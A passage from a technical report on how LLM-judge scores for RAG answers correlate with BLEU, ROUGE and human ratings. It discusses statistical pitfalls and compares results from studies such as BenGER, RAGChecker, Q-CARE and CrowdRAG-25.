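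Calibration can remove much of this difference. Sunkavalli recommends using 30 to 100 essays with human scores to adjust a judge's scale. In the worst case, calibration reduced the share of essays a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. It did not remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays.

### When the answers are too similar

Correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose human ratings measure quality perfectly, and a judge's score equals quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If s is the standard deviation of quality among the answers, the expected correlation is

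r = s / √(s² + 0.5²).

This gives a correlation of 0.89 for s = 1, 0.71 for s = 0.5 and 0.45 for s = 0.25. The judge's errors are the same size in each case, but they lower the correlation more when the answers are closer together. Statisticians call this restricted range.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the yes-or-no items of a checklist rank answers. In simulations with a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied. Zhu took the error rate from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 short science answers. KR-20 was 0.52 both for those verdicts and for error-free labels of the same answers, so it was almost no help in assessing the judge.

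In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues calculated correlations among translations of the same source text, first using all the translations and then only those without major errors. Spearman's ρ fell from 0.30 to 0.15 for BLEU and from 0.46 to 0.37 for the GPT-4-based judge. Correlations can also fall when whole systems are compared. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes results in which leading metrics reached r = 0.9 over a large group of translation systems, but some correlations were negative among the four best.

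As RAG systems improve, their answers may become more alike in quality. A judge's correlation with human ratings can then fall even if the judge is as accurate as before. Conversely, adding obviously bad answers to the test set can raise the correlation. A paper that reports a correlation should therefore also report the spread of the human ratings.

#### Nearly identical scores

Pearson's r is undefined if either rater gives every answer the same score, because the denominator in its formula is then zero. If nearly all scores are the same, r is defined but can depend on a single answer. Suppose people rate 29 of 30 answers 5 and one answer 3, while a judge rates 29 answers 5 and one answer 4. Then r is 1 if both lower scores go to the same answer, and −0.03 if they go to different answers.

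Cohen's kappa has a similar weakness, as the earlier faithfulness results from Rehman and colleagues showed. In one of their experiments, both annotators rated all 30 answers fully relevant, so their kappa was undefined despite perfect agreement. The gpt-4o-mini judge matched them on 90% of the answers but got a kappa of 0. In another experiment, two annotators checked whether the context supported 30 statements from the reference answers. They disagreed on only one, but kappa was again 0 because one annotator marked every statement as supported.

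Rehman and colleagues report Gwet's AC1 as an alternative to kappa. It has the same form, but for two labels it estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged across raters. This estimate shrinks as one label becomes dominant, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. For the 30 statements, AC1 was 0.97.

AC1 can be high even for a useless judge. If people find 95% of statements supported and a judge accepts every statement without reading it, AC1 is about 0.95 and kappa is 0. For a faithfulness judge, it is more informative to report the share of unsupported statements it accepted and the share of supported ones it rejected. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

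### Noise lowers the correlation

Human ratings and judge scores both contain some random error. A person may overlook a sentence, and a judge may give a different score when it grades the same answer again. These errors widen the spread of the scores, which increases the denominator of r. If the errors are independent of each other and of the answers' quality, they add nothing to the numerator on average. The result is

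observed r = true r × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human ratings),

where reliability is the share of a score's variance that doesn't come from random error. With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the observed correlation would be about 0.67.

The ratings of Brabant's two evaluators correlated at 0.85, which Brabant treats as an estimate of the highest correlation a metric could reach. The formula gives a higher limit. If both evaluators are equally noisy, each has a reliability of 0.85, and the average of their ratings, which Brabant uses as the standard, has a reliability of 2 × 0.85 / (1 + 0.85) = 0.92. A metric with no random error that measured exactly what the evaluators have in common could therefore correlate with that average at √0.92, or about 0.96.

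Averaging a judge's scores over several runs reduces random error but not consistent mistakes. Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made scores more stable but not more accurate. BLEU has no such random error, but its scores depend on the wording of the reference answer, which has much the same effect as noise.

### Correlations do not chain

A judge and BLEU can both correlate with people but not with each other, as the range for *KoBLEX* showed earlier. That range comes from a general formula. Write a for the correlation between the judge and people, and b for the correlation between BLEU and people, both over the same answers. The correlation between the judge and BLEU must then lie between

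ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.35, ab is 0.21 and the square root is about 0.75. The correlation can therefore be anywhere from about −0.54 to 0.96.

The range is so wide because the human ratings account for only a² = 36% of the variance in the judge's scores and b² = 12% of the variance in BLEU. The remaining variance in the two scores can be related in any way. If both give higher scores to long answers but people don't care about length, the judge and BLEU could correlate strongly. If the judge rewards paraphrases that BLEU penalises, the correlation could be negative. The correlation must be positive only if a and b are both positive and a² + b² is greater than 1. The *KoBLEX* correlations, 0.85 and 0.52, narrowly miss this condition.

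The translation metrics that Perrella and colleagues tested provide a real example. XCOMET-Ensemble, a metric trained on human ratings, had a pooled correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of the translations, and the model that saw only the source text had one of 0.54. Given these two figures, the correlation between XCOMET-Ensemble and the source-only model could have been anywhere from −0.29 to 0.99. It was 0.75, so XCOMET-Ensemble correlated more strongly with a model that never saw the translations than with the human ratings.

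## How closely do judge scores follow BLEU?

Few studies of RAG systems report a correlation between a judge's scores and BLEU. Papers that compute both, such as Ru and colleagues and *KoBLEX*, often correlate each with human ratings but not with each other. The reported correlations between judge scores and BLEU or similar metrics range from about 0 to 0.75 across individual answers. They depend mostly on what the judge rates, whether it sees the reference answer, and how long and formulaic the answers are.

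Other papers only list average scores. *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems* (Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues, 2025) compared two systems on 50 questions in Portuguese from a consulting company. The system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash had a BLEU score of 0.108, and the one built on GPT-4o-mini had 0.073. The judge was Prometheus 2, a model trained for grading. When it rated answers one at a time, its ranking was the reverse of BLEU's, with GPT-4o-mini slightly ahead at an average of 4.1 against 4.0. When it compared the two answers directly, its ranking matched BLEU's, and it picked Gemini's answer in 60% of cases.

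### German legal answers

The most detailed figures come from BenGER, which tests legal reasoning and involves no retrieval. Nagl and colleagues had 12 language models answer three sets of tasks. GPT-5.4-mini graded every answer against the reference solution, the same text BLEU used. The table gives Pearson's r between the judge's score and each metric, pooled over all models and tasks. The last row instead gives Spearman's ρ between the 12 models' average scores. Nagl and colleagues report the first of the three values in that row, and the other two are calculated from the averages they list.

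| | New exam cases | Published exam cases | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 15 | 581 | 531 |
| Answers | 180 | 6,959 | 6,365 |
| Average length, by model | 691–2,355 words | 699–2,796 words | 49–167 words |
| Average BLEU, by model | 0.010–0.101 | 0.004–0.081 | 0.025–0.035 |
| r with BLEU | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| r with ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| r with METEOR | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
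| r with BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| r with embedding similarity | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| ρ with BLEU, 12 models | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

ROUGE followed the judge more closely than BLEU on all three sets. Embedding similarity did badly on the exam cases, probably because every answer to a case is about the same topic.

Nagl and colleagues attribute the high correlation between word overlap and judge scores to the fixed form of German exam writing. A student states which rule might apply, defines its requirements, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. Lawyers also cite a statute in only one way, so an answer that relies on "§ 823 Abs. 1 BGB" shares a run of several words with any reference solution that cites it too. This fixed form raises the correlation only if better answers share more of the reference's citations and definitions, which is plausible here because the judge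 gives points for naming the right rules.

#### Length

Length probably explains a good deal too. On the published exam cases, BLEU ranks the 12 models almost exactly by average answer length (ρ = 0.99, calculated from the listed averages). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, 2,796 words on average, and had the highest BLEU. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 wrote about 700 words each and tied for the lowest BLEU. BLEU's brevity penalty would have this effect if the reference solutions are longer than most of the answers.

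The judge's scores also rise with answer length on this set, though less closely than BLEU's (ρ = 0.71 over the 12 models). BLEU and the judge could therefore agree on the models' ranking largely because both give longer answers higher scores. Longer answers may deserve the judge's higher scores, since a thorough solution to a legal case takes space. BLEU doesn't assess thoroughness, so it misranks models when longer answers aren't better. For example, the judge put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 1,558 words per answer, while BLEU put it sixth.

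On the short questions, BLEU correlated less strongly with length (ρ = 0.50), and the models' average BLEU scores hardly differed. The judge's averages still differed clearly, ranging from 67 to 83 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third with the judge and tied for eighth on BLEU, while Llama 4 ranked ninth with the judge and first on BLEU.

#### Why the short questions differ

The short questions ask for a yes or no with a brief justification. Wrong decisions were the most common serious error, and even the best model got 17% of decisions wrong. An answer that says "no" instead of "yes" may lose most of its marks with the judge but only one matching word in BLEU. Answers of 50 to 170 words also share few four-word runs with the reference, so a single shared phrase can change BLEU considerably. The metric chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, had the highest correlation on this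 set, 0.33. It gives partial credit when a German word appears with a different ending or inside a compound.

The grading rubric changed along with the length of the answers. On the exam cases, the judge scored ten aspects of an answer, including structure and the choice of what to discuss in depth. It scored four on the short questions: the result, legal knowledge, application to the facts and clarity. BenGER can't separate the effect of the rubric change from the effect of shorter answers and looser form.

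The drop from 0.58 to 0.42 between the two sets of exam cases is harder to explain, because the judge, the rubric and the form of the answers were the same. The published cases range from first exercises to state examinations. Their reference solutions probably vary more in length and style, which would change BLEU without changing the quality of the answers.

#### Does the judge reward the reference's wording?

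A judge that sees the reference solution could favour answers that sound like it, which would raise its correlation with BLEU. Nagl and colleagues tested this on 45 solutions that people had also graded. They subtracted the average human grade from the judge's score and correlated the difference with BLEU. The correlation was −0.54, so the judge's scores tended to fall relative to the human grades as overlap with the reference rose. Nagl and colleagues conclude that the judge has no bias towards the reference's style.

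This test could miss a bias towards the reference's wording if the judge uses a narrower range of scores than people do. Such a judge overrates poor answers and underrates good ones, so the judge's score minus the human score will correlate negatively with anything that rises with quality, including BLEU. This judge may well have a narrower range. Its averages for the 11 models that people also graded run from 38 to 69, while the human averages run from 20 to 78, though people graded only one or two answers per model.

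The correlation also depends on who wrote the answers. The same judge graded solutions that people wrote for the 15 new exam cases. Its scores correlated with BLEU at 0.58 for solutions by language models, 0.35 for 65 solutions that people wrote unaided, and 0.27 for 155 that they wrote with AI help. A correlation measured on one group of writers therefore does not reliably predict the correlation for another, even with the same tasks, references and judge.

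### When the judge doesn't see the reference answer

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the few published correlations from an actual RAG system. Their tool computes BLEU, but their correlation tables use BEM, the trained classifier of answer equivalence, because it had worked best among the older metrics. BEM can accept paraphrases, so BLEU would probably agree less than BEM with a judge of correctness.

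The test sets contained 50 questions about books, 50 about films and 50 in Italian about asset management. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo served as judges. Answer correctness is an F1 score for the overlap between the factual statements in the answer and those in the reference. Answer relevance doesn't use the reference. In the Ragas version, a model writes questions that the answer would fit and compares them with the real question. In the version from TruLens, another evaluation toolkit, the model rates relevance directly. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score and BEM across the questions in each set.

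| Judge score | Judge | Books | Films | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | GPT-4-turbo | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Relevance, Ragas | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Relevance, Ragas | GPT-4-turbo | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Relevance, TruLens | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Relevance, TruLens | GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

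On books and films, every correctness score correlated more strongly with BEM than any relevance score did, partly because the correctness judge and BEM use the same reference answer. If a reference is incomplete or oddly worded, both scores fall on the same question. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because relevance and correctness are also different qualities. Answer A in the insurance example is perfectly relevant but wrong.

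On the finance questions, correctness correlated with BEM at only 0.28, which is barely distinguishable from 0 with 50 questions. These questions often need information from several paragraphs, and their reference answers are detailed and conversational. The low correlation fits BenGER, where the correlation was lowest on answers without a fixed form. But the long answers in BenGER had the higher correlations, unlike the detailed finance answers, so length alone doesn't determine the correlation.

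All these coefficients come from a single RAG system, so they may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

### When the judge rates faithfulness

BLEU approximates correctness at best, so it should follow a faithfulness judge less closely than a correctness judge. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, show how much correctness and faithfulness can differ. They collected 16,800 answers from ten models to questions about a simulated retail business. Language-model judges assessed whether each answer was correct and, separately, whether the retrieved evidence supported it.

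| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.0% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | 24.7% | 32.4% |

About a quarter of the answers were supported by the retrieved evidence but wrong. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.57 between correctness and support. Even an overlap metric that matched every correctness verdict would therefore have correlated with the support verdicts at only about 0.57. BLEU makes many errors, so its correlation with support may well be much lower.

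Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, measured the correlation with faithfulness directly. The task was to turn a small graph of facts into text. For example, given a fact that links Austria to Austrian German by the relation "language", a system could write "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria". This resembles the writing step of RAG, with the graph as the context, but it involves no retrieval and the texts are only a few sentences long.

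Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, saw the graph and the text but no reference. They answered yes or no to whether the graph supports every fact in the text, whether the names and values are right, and whether the relations are right. Over six systems on the 2017 edition of the WebNLG benchmark, Spearman's ρ between the judges' faithfulness score and eight reference-based metrics, including BLEU, ranged from 0.06 to 0.36. The eight metrics correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.92, even though some count words and others use trained models, so a second reference-based metric adds little independent evidence.

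#### How BLEU ranked the same systems

Priyanka and colleagues had further trained (fine-tuned) two of the six systems on texts from the same benchmark. The other four were general-purpose models that received three examples in the prompt. The table gives BLEU scores (0–100) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's faithfulness scores (0–1) for the 2017 and 2020 editions of WebNLG.

| System | BLEU, 2017 | Faithfulness, 2017 | BLEU, 2020 | Faithfulness, 2020 |
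|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 58.6 | 0.878 | 54.2 | 0.882 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 55.4 | 0.840 | 51.5 | 0.824 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 55.5 | 0.952 | 54.0 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-4 | 53.7 | 0.974 | 54.9 | 0.970 |
| Granite-4.2 | 52.9 | 0.943 | 51.9 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.9 | 0.956 | 52.1 | 0.959 |

On the 2017 edition, T5-large had the highest BLEU score and GPT-5-mini the lowest. The judge ranked the two fine-tuned systems last and found at least one fault in 17.5% and 23.2% of their texts, against 4.5% to 9.7% for the prompted systems. Fine-tuning teaches a model to phrase things as the references do, which raises its BLEU score even when a text gets a name wrong or reverses a relation, because most of the words still match.

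T5-large had the highest BLEU but nearly the lowest information preservation. The judge's coverage score is the share of the graph's facts that the text states. On the 2017 edition, T5-large scored 0.956, while the prompted systems scored 0.989 to 0.992.

The rankings imply that the system-level ρ between BLEU and faithfulness was −0.49 on the 2017 edition and 0.60 on the 2020 edition. The judge's scores hardly changed between editions, but T5-large lost its lead in BLEU and T5-Gemma2 fell to last place. With only six systems, a few points of BLEU were enough to reverse the sign of the correlation.

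#### What the judge missed

The judges overstate the difference between the two types of system. Priyanka and colleagues manually checked the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra produced for the same 110 graphs. They found faithfulness errors in 14 texts from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of T5-large's faulty texts contained wrong names or contradictions, and the judges caught nearly all of these errors. The errors in Nemotron's nine faulty texts were all plausible additions that the graph didn't support, and each judge flagged at most one of these texts. BLEU scored T5-large too far above Nemotron, but the judges also overestimated how much more faithful Nemotron was. The person who settled disputed annotations could see the judges' explanations, which is a weakness of the annotation.

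In RAG, it is a serious problem if a judge misses claims that the assistant invented, such as five years of fire cover. A faithfulness judge may correlate poorly with BLEU and still miss these errors, which are the ones a developer most needs to find.

### Short answers with fixed wording

At the other end of the range, a simple rule and a judge can give nearly identical scores. Many questions in the retail study have a number, date, name or list as their answer. Choi and colleagues converted these answers to a standard form and used a rule to compare them with the reference. The rule accepted 46.8% of 10,890 answers, and the judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, accepted 47.3%. The two shares were identical for dates and times and differed most for names (53.9% against 54.7%).

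These are averages, which can match even when the two scores differ on many individual answers. Such widespread differences seem unlikely here, because the averages also match within each type of answer, and the judge agreed almost perfectly with three human annotators on a sample of 2,500 answers.

The rule is not BLEU, which would be a poor choice for one-word answers such as "$7.13" because they contain no n-grams longer than one word. The result shows that a judge adds little when the acceptable wording is fixed and a program can recognise it.

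The agreement weakens when the wording varies. Choi and colleagues also used a cruder check, which accepts an answer only if it contains the reference answer as an exact string. Averaged over the ten models and all 1,680 questions, including those with free-text answers, this check accepted 29% of answers and the judge 41%. Yet the two ranked the models almost identically (ρ of about 0.98, calculated from the listed scores). The check rejects many good answers, but seemingly at a similar rate for every model, so a developer who only wanted to know which of these models is best could have used it.

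*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) notes that a string check always returns 0 when the reference answers are long, and that token recall depends heavily on common words. Its evaluation therefore relies mostly on a judge.

### What a low correlation means

If a judge's scores and BLEU correlate at 0.13, a developer can't use BLEU as a cheap replacement for the judge on those answers. The low correlation doesn't show which score is faulty.

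The judge may simply have made mistakes. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a German question about which kind of dragon nests in certain coastal mountains. The reference answer was the single word "Westwinddrachen". The system gave that answer and quoted the sentence that proved it. A person graded the response 4, but the judge wrongly gave it a 1, the lowest grade. Token recall, an overlap metric, would have correctly given it the maximum score of 1.

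Errors in the reference answers could also explain some of the 15 answers about Bangladeshi law that combined a high ROUGE-L with the lowest faithfulness grade. The reference answers in *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* came from a larger model, and the system under test was trained to imitate that model. A high ROUGE-L therefore shows that the system reproduced the larger model's wording. If the larger model had invented a legal provision, a close copy of its answer would deserve both the high ROUGE-L and the low grade.

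A high correlation between judge scores and BLEU can also be misleading. In BenGER, the judge and BLEU rank the models fairly similarly, and both give higher scores to models that write longer answers. If a developer shortened a model's answers without losing any content, BLEU would probably fall even though the answers were as good as before.

An evaluator who finds a low correlation can narrow down the cause by having the judge grade correctness against the same reference answer that BLEU uses. If the correlation rises sharply, the original judge was probably measuring something else, such as faithfulness. If it stays low on short factual answers, where there is little room for disagreement, there are probably errors in the judge's grades or the references. On long free-text answers, a low correlation is normal and is little evidence against either score. The most informative answers to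 read are those with high overlap and a low grade, or the reverse, because the reader has to decide which score is right. A person can read 50 such answers in an afternoon and see which score is usually wrong.

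## Do judge scores or BLEU agree better with people?

The best judge-based scores agree with people more closely than BLEU does, but many agree no better than BLEU, and some much worse. The result depends on what people rated, which model acted as the judge, which reference answer BLEU was computed against, and how reliable the human ratings were.

In the broadest comparison, from 2024, Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker against 13 other metrics on answers from their eight RAG systems. Each of the 28 possible pairs of systems answered one question from each of ten fields, which gave 280 pairs of answers. Two annotators compared the answers in each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality, on a five-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Ru and colleagues converted these labels to numbers from −2 to 2 and correlated them with the difference between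 each metric's scores for the two answers. Both answers respond to the same question, so its difficulty cancels out. Llama 3 70B was the judge for nearly all the metrics that needed one.

The table gives Pearson's r between each metric and the annotators' preferences. ARES, like TruLens, is a toolkit that uses a judge's direct ratings. For CRUD-RAG's recall, a model writes questions from the reference answer, and recall is the share of them that can be answered from the system's answer.

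| Score | Compares the answer with | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | Reference answer | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ragas, answer similarity | Reference answer | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | Reference answer | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| CRUD-RAG, recall | Reference answer | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Ragas, answer correctness | Reference answer | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
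| BLEU | Reference answer | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| TruLens, answer relevance | Question | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | Reference answer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| CRUD-RAG, precision | Reference answer | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| TruLens, groundedness | Context | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| ARES, answer relevance | Question and context | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Ragas, answer relevance | Question | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
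| ARES, faithfulness | Context | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Ragas, faithfulness | Context | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| One annotator against the other | – | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Nine of the metrics RAGChecker was compared with use a language model, either as a judge or to write questions. Only two of the nine correlate clearly better with people's overall preference than BLEU does, and none correlates as well as ROUGE-L, which only measures word overlap. The strongest metric RAGChecker was compared with, answer similarity from Ragas, compares embeddings and doesn't use a judge.

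RAGChecker's lead over BLEU in agreement with people is much larger for completeness than for correctness. This fits BLEU's weakness at detecting missing content. ROUGE-L, which includes recall, agrees with people better on completeness than on correctness.

Ru and colleagues treat the annotators' correlation of 0.70 as an upper bound for any metric. As with Brabant's two evaluators, the true limit is higher. A metric's correlation with a single annotator could be as high as √0.70, or about 0.84. RAGChecker therefore has more room for improvement than the last row of the table suggests.

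### What the people rated

The scores that compare the answer only with the context are near the bottom of the table. They may still measure faithfulness well, because the annotators weren't rating it. People would rarely prefer a faithful answer that doesn't address the question, such as "frost damage is excluded" in the insurance example. The eight systems also differed little in faithfulness. By RAGChecker's count, the context supported between 88% and 96% of their claims on average, so even a perfect faithfulness score might have explained few of the preferences.

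Brabant found a similar pattern in 2026, using 96 French questions about a telecoms business and scores from four evaluation toolkits. Two company employees rated each answer from 1 to 5 with a single rubric combining correctness and relevance. The faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with these ratings, as Brabant had expected, because those scores don't use the reference answer. RAGChecker's scores correlated very strongly, especially its recall, and METEOR correlated surprisingly well for a measure some consider obsolete.

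The rubric separates faithfulness from quality. If the retriever misses the right passage and the system replies "I don't know", the reply contains nothing invented but scores only 3 out of 5 under the rubric. METEOR and RAGChecker's recall metric both emphasise recall, so their success may mean that the raters mostly marked answers down for missing information. But all the answers came from one system, so part of METEOR's correlation could reflect how hard the questions were. With only 96 answers, the margin of error is also wide.

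Retrieval scores also measured something related to the ratings but not identical to them. The share of the relevant text found by the retriever had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ratings. When Brabant checked only whether the retriever had found the right document, the correlation fell to 0.05.

### Why BLEU did well on one faithfulness test

BLEU can appear to measure faithfulness well if the test is easy enough. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on WikiEval, the 50 questions that Es and colleagues had used to validate Ragas. In 86% of cases, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer that people considered more faithful. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did so in 90% of cases, the Ragas faithfulness score in 91% to 94% depending on the judge model, and RAGChecker's in 93% to 96%.

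BLEU probably succeeds on WikiEval because ChatGPT was given the Wikipedia passage for only one of the two answers. That answer will usually repeat names, dates and phrases from the passage, so counting shared words can identify it. Suppose one model is given the insurance policy and replies "the policy covers water damage for two years", while another answers without it and replies "most home insurance covers sudden leaks". Measured against the policy text, the first reply would get a higher BLEU score than the second, but so would answer A, which wrongly gives the period as ten years.

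The brevity penalty does little harm here, even when answers are scored against a long passage. The test depends only on which of two scores is higher, and if the answers are about equally long, the penalty reduces both scores by about the same factor.

How ties are counted also affects the comparison. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, TruLens never gave the less faithful answer a higher score, but it gave both answers the same score on 28% of the questions. If a tie counts as half right, TruLens is right 86% of the time, the same as BLEU. BLEU had no ties, but it gave the less faithful answer a higher score on seven of the 50 questions. A developer who only wants to act on clear differences might still prefer TruLens.

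### The same answers with different judges

Li and colleagues also repeated the correctness part of the 2024 comparison on the same 280 pairs, with newer judges. The table gives Pearson's r between the scores and people's correctness preferences. Where a range appears, the judges were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o. For ARES and TruLens, both columns show the toolkit's best-performing score.

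| Score | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ARES | 0.19 | 0.35–0.42 |
| TruLens | 0.35 | 0.40–0.43 |
| RAGChecker, precision | 0.50 | 0.46–0.50 |

ARES's correlation roughly doubled, most likely because of the newer judges or a different implementation. The changes for BLEU and ROUGE-L are more surprising, because neither uses a judge and the answers were the same. Their ranking reversed, probably because the two teams used different settings for processing the text or smoothing BLEU. If settings alone can change a correlation by 0.08 or 0.09, a gap of that size between correlations from two different papers is weak evidence of a real difference.

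In the 2025 results, every judge-based toolkit agreed with people on correctness better than BLEU did, but the toolkits' lead over other baselines is less secure. ROUGE-L (Spearman's ρ of 0.43) and BERTScore (0.44) ranked people's preferences nearly as well as RAGChecker's precision (0.43 to 0.47).

A more capable general-purpose model didn't reliably make a better judge. ARES and TruLens had lower correlations when they used GPT-4o instead of Qwen2.5 72B, and RAGChecker's correlation was almost unchanged.

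The procedure and the training seem to matter at least as much as the judge's size. Li and colleagues trained RAG-Zeval, a judge with 7 billion parameters, without human labels. They had a model write four answers to each of 5,500 questions and varied how strongly each answer relied on the passage, so they knew the intended ranking in advance. The judge split the answers into claims, quoted evidence and decided which claims the passage supported, and it received a reward when the resulting scores put the answers in the intended order. This training raised its correlation with human judgments of correctness from 0.43 to 0.50, level with RAGChecker using GPT-4o. A version trained to output only the ranking, without checking claims, reached 0.36.

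Even a good procedure needs a capable model, as Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, found with their method, Q-CARE. It needs no reference answer. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and the answer into claims, then computes three scores:

- completeness is the share of sub-questions that the answer fully addresses
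- conciseness is the share of claims that help to address them
- verifiableness is the share of claims that the retrieved passages support.

Q-CARE's correlation with human labels for completeness depended heavily on the judge. On questions with a definite answer, it was 0.52 with Qwen3-30B and 0.51 with GPT-5-mini, but only 0.14 with Llama 3.1 8B. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-30B reached 0.47 and GPT-5-mini only 0.23. GPT-5-mini had the highest correlation for verifiableness on the same questions, 0.71, so a judge that agrees well with people on one quality may agree poorly on another.

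### Short and long reference answers

Word-overlap scores agree best with people when a question has one short answer. Choi and colleagues show this with 320 questions, half with a definite answer and half open-ended. Eight models, from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5, answered them. The human score used for comparison was the average of people's labels for the three Q-CARE qualities.

| Score | Definite answer | Open-ended |
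|---|---|---|
| One text contains the other | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Q-CARE, Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The check in the first row accepts an answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. On open-ended questions, such matches are rare, and the check's correlation with people's judgments is almost zero. ROUGE-L's correlation is also much lower on these questions, because a single reference can't include every good explanation. Q-CARE's correlation falls less, because it compares the answer with the question and the retrieved passages.

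*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found an even larger drop for ROUGE-L. People rated Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with reference answers. Malin and colleagues call this faithfulness, but this report calls it correctness because the raters had to accept the reference even when it was outdated. The study has about 100 human judgments for each type of task. In the table, the first judge score is a rating of up to 5, and the second is a yes-or-no verdict adjusted for the model's confidence. Lexical match requires the answer to contain the reference answer.

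| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Questions about a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, rating | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Judge, verdict with confidence | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Lexical match | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

On long answers, both judge scores agree with people far better than ROUGE-L does, but on questions about a conversation, simple lexical match does better than either. Malin and colleagues suspect that strange questions and misleading reference answers lowered the correlations on this task. For example, no method can sensibly grade answers to a question that asks which time of day a reporter and federal workers "have in common" and has the reference answer "For the first time".

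The two judge scores also differ by almost 0.2 on this task, although they use the same kind of judge. The rating was better on short answers, and the verdict was better on conversations, so the prompt with the highest correlation on one task may not be the best on the next.

### A test in which BLEU and GPT-4o both did badly

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against judges. On its collection, CrowdRAG-25, both BLEU and a GPT-4o judge agreed poorly with people.

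For each of 65 questions from TREC 2024, the collection has human comparisons of six answers of about 250 words each. People and GPT-4o each wrote three of the answers: a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs on seven qualities, including how well an answer addresses the question, how broadly and deeply it covers the topic, and how easy it is to follow. They didn't judge factual correctness or agreement with the sources, so the results don't apply to faithfulness.

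To test BLEU, Gienapp and colleagues combined the workers' choices into a ranking of the six answers to each question. The top answer became the reference, and BLEU ranked the other five by their overlap with it. Spearman's ρ between BLEU's ranking and people's ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the quality being judged. When only the best and worst of the five answers counted, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. The highest value, 0.477 for logical coherence, means BLEU put the two answers in the right order for 48 of the 65 questions. BLEU did better than ROUGE-L and BERTScore on most qualities.

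Even these results may overstate how well BLEU agrees with people. People generally preferred GPT-4o's answers, which averaged 4.2 out of 6 for overall quality, against 2.8 for those by human writers, so GPT-4o had probably written many of the references. BLEU could then have ranked GPT-4o's other answers highly just because they were phrased like the references, which would have matched people's preferences without measuring quality.

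The GPT-4o judge saw the question and two answers, but no reference. Its agreement with the combined human labels (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.00 and 0.16. Agreement was lowest for depth of coverage, at 0.00 or 0.01 depending on the prompt, and was 0.06 or 0.08 for breadth. Depth and breadth are the two qualities closest to information preservation.

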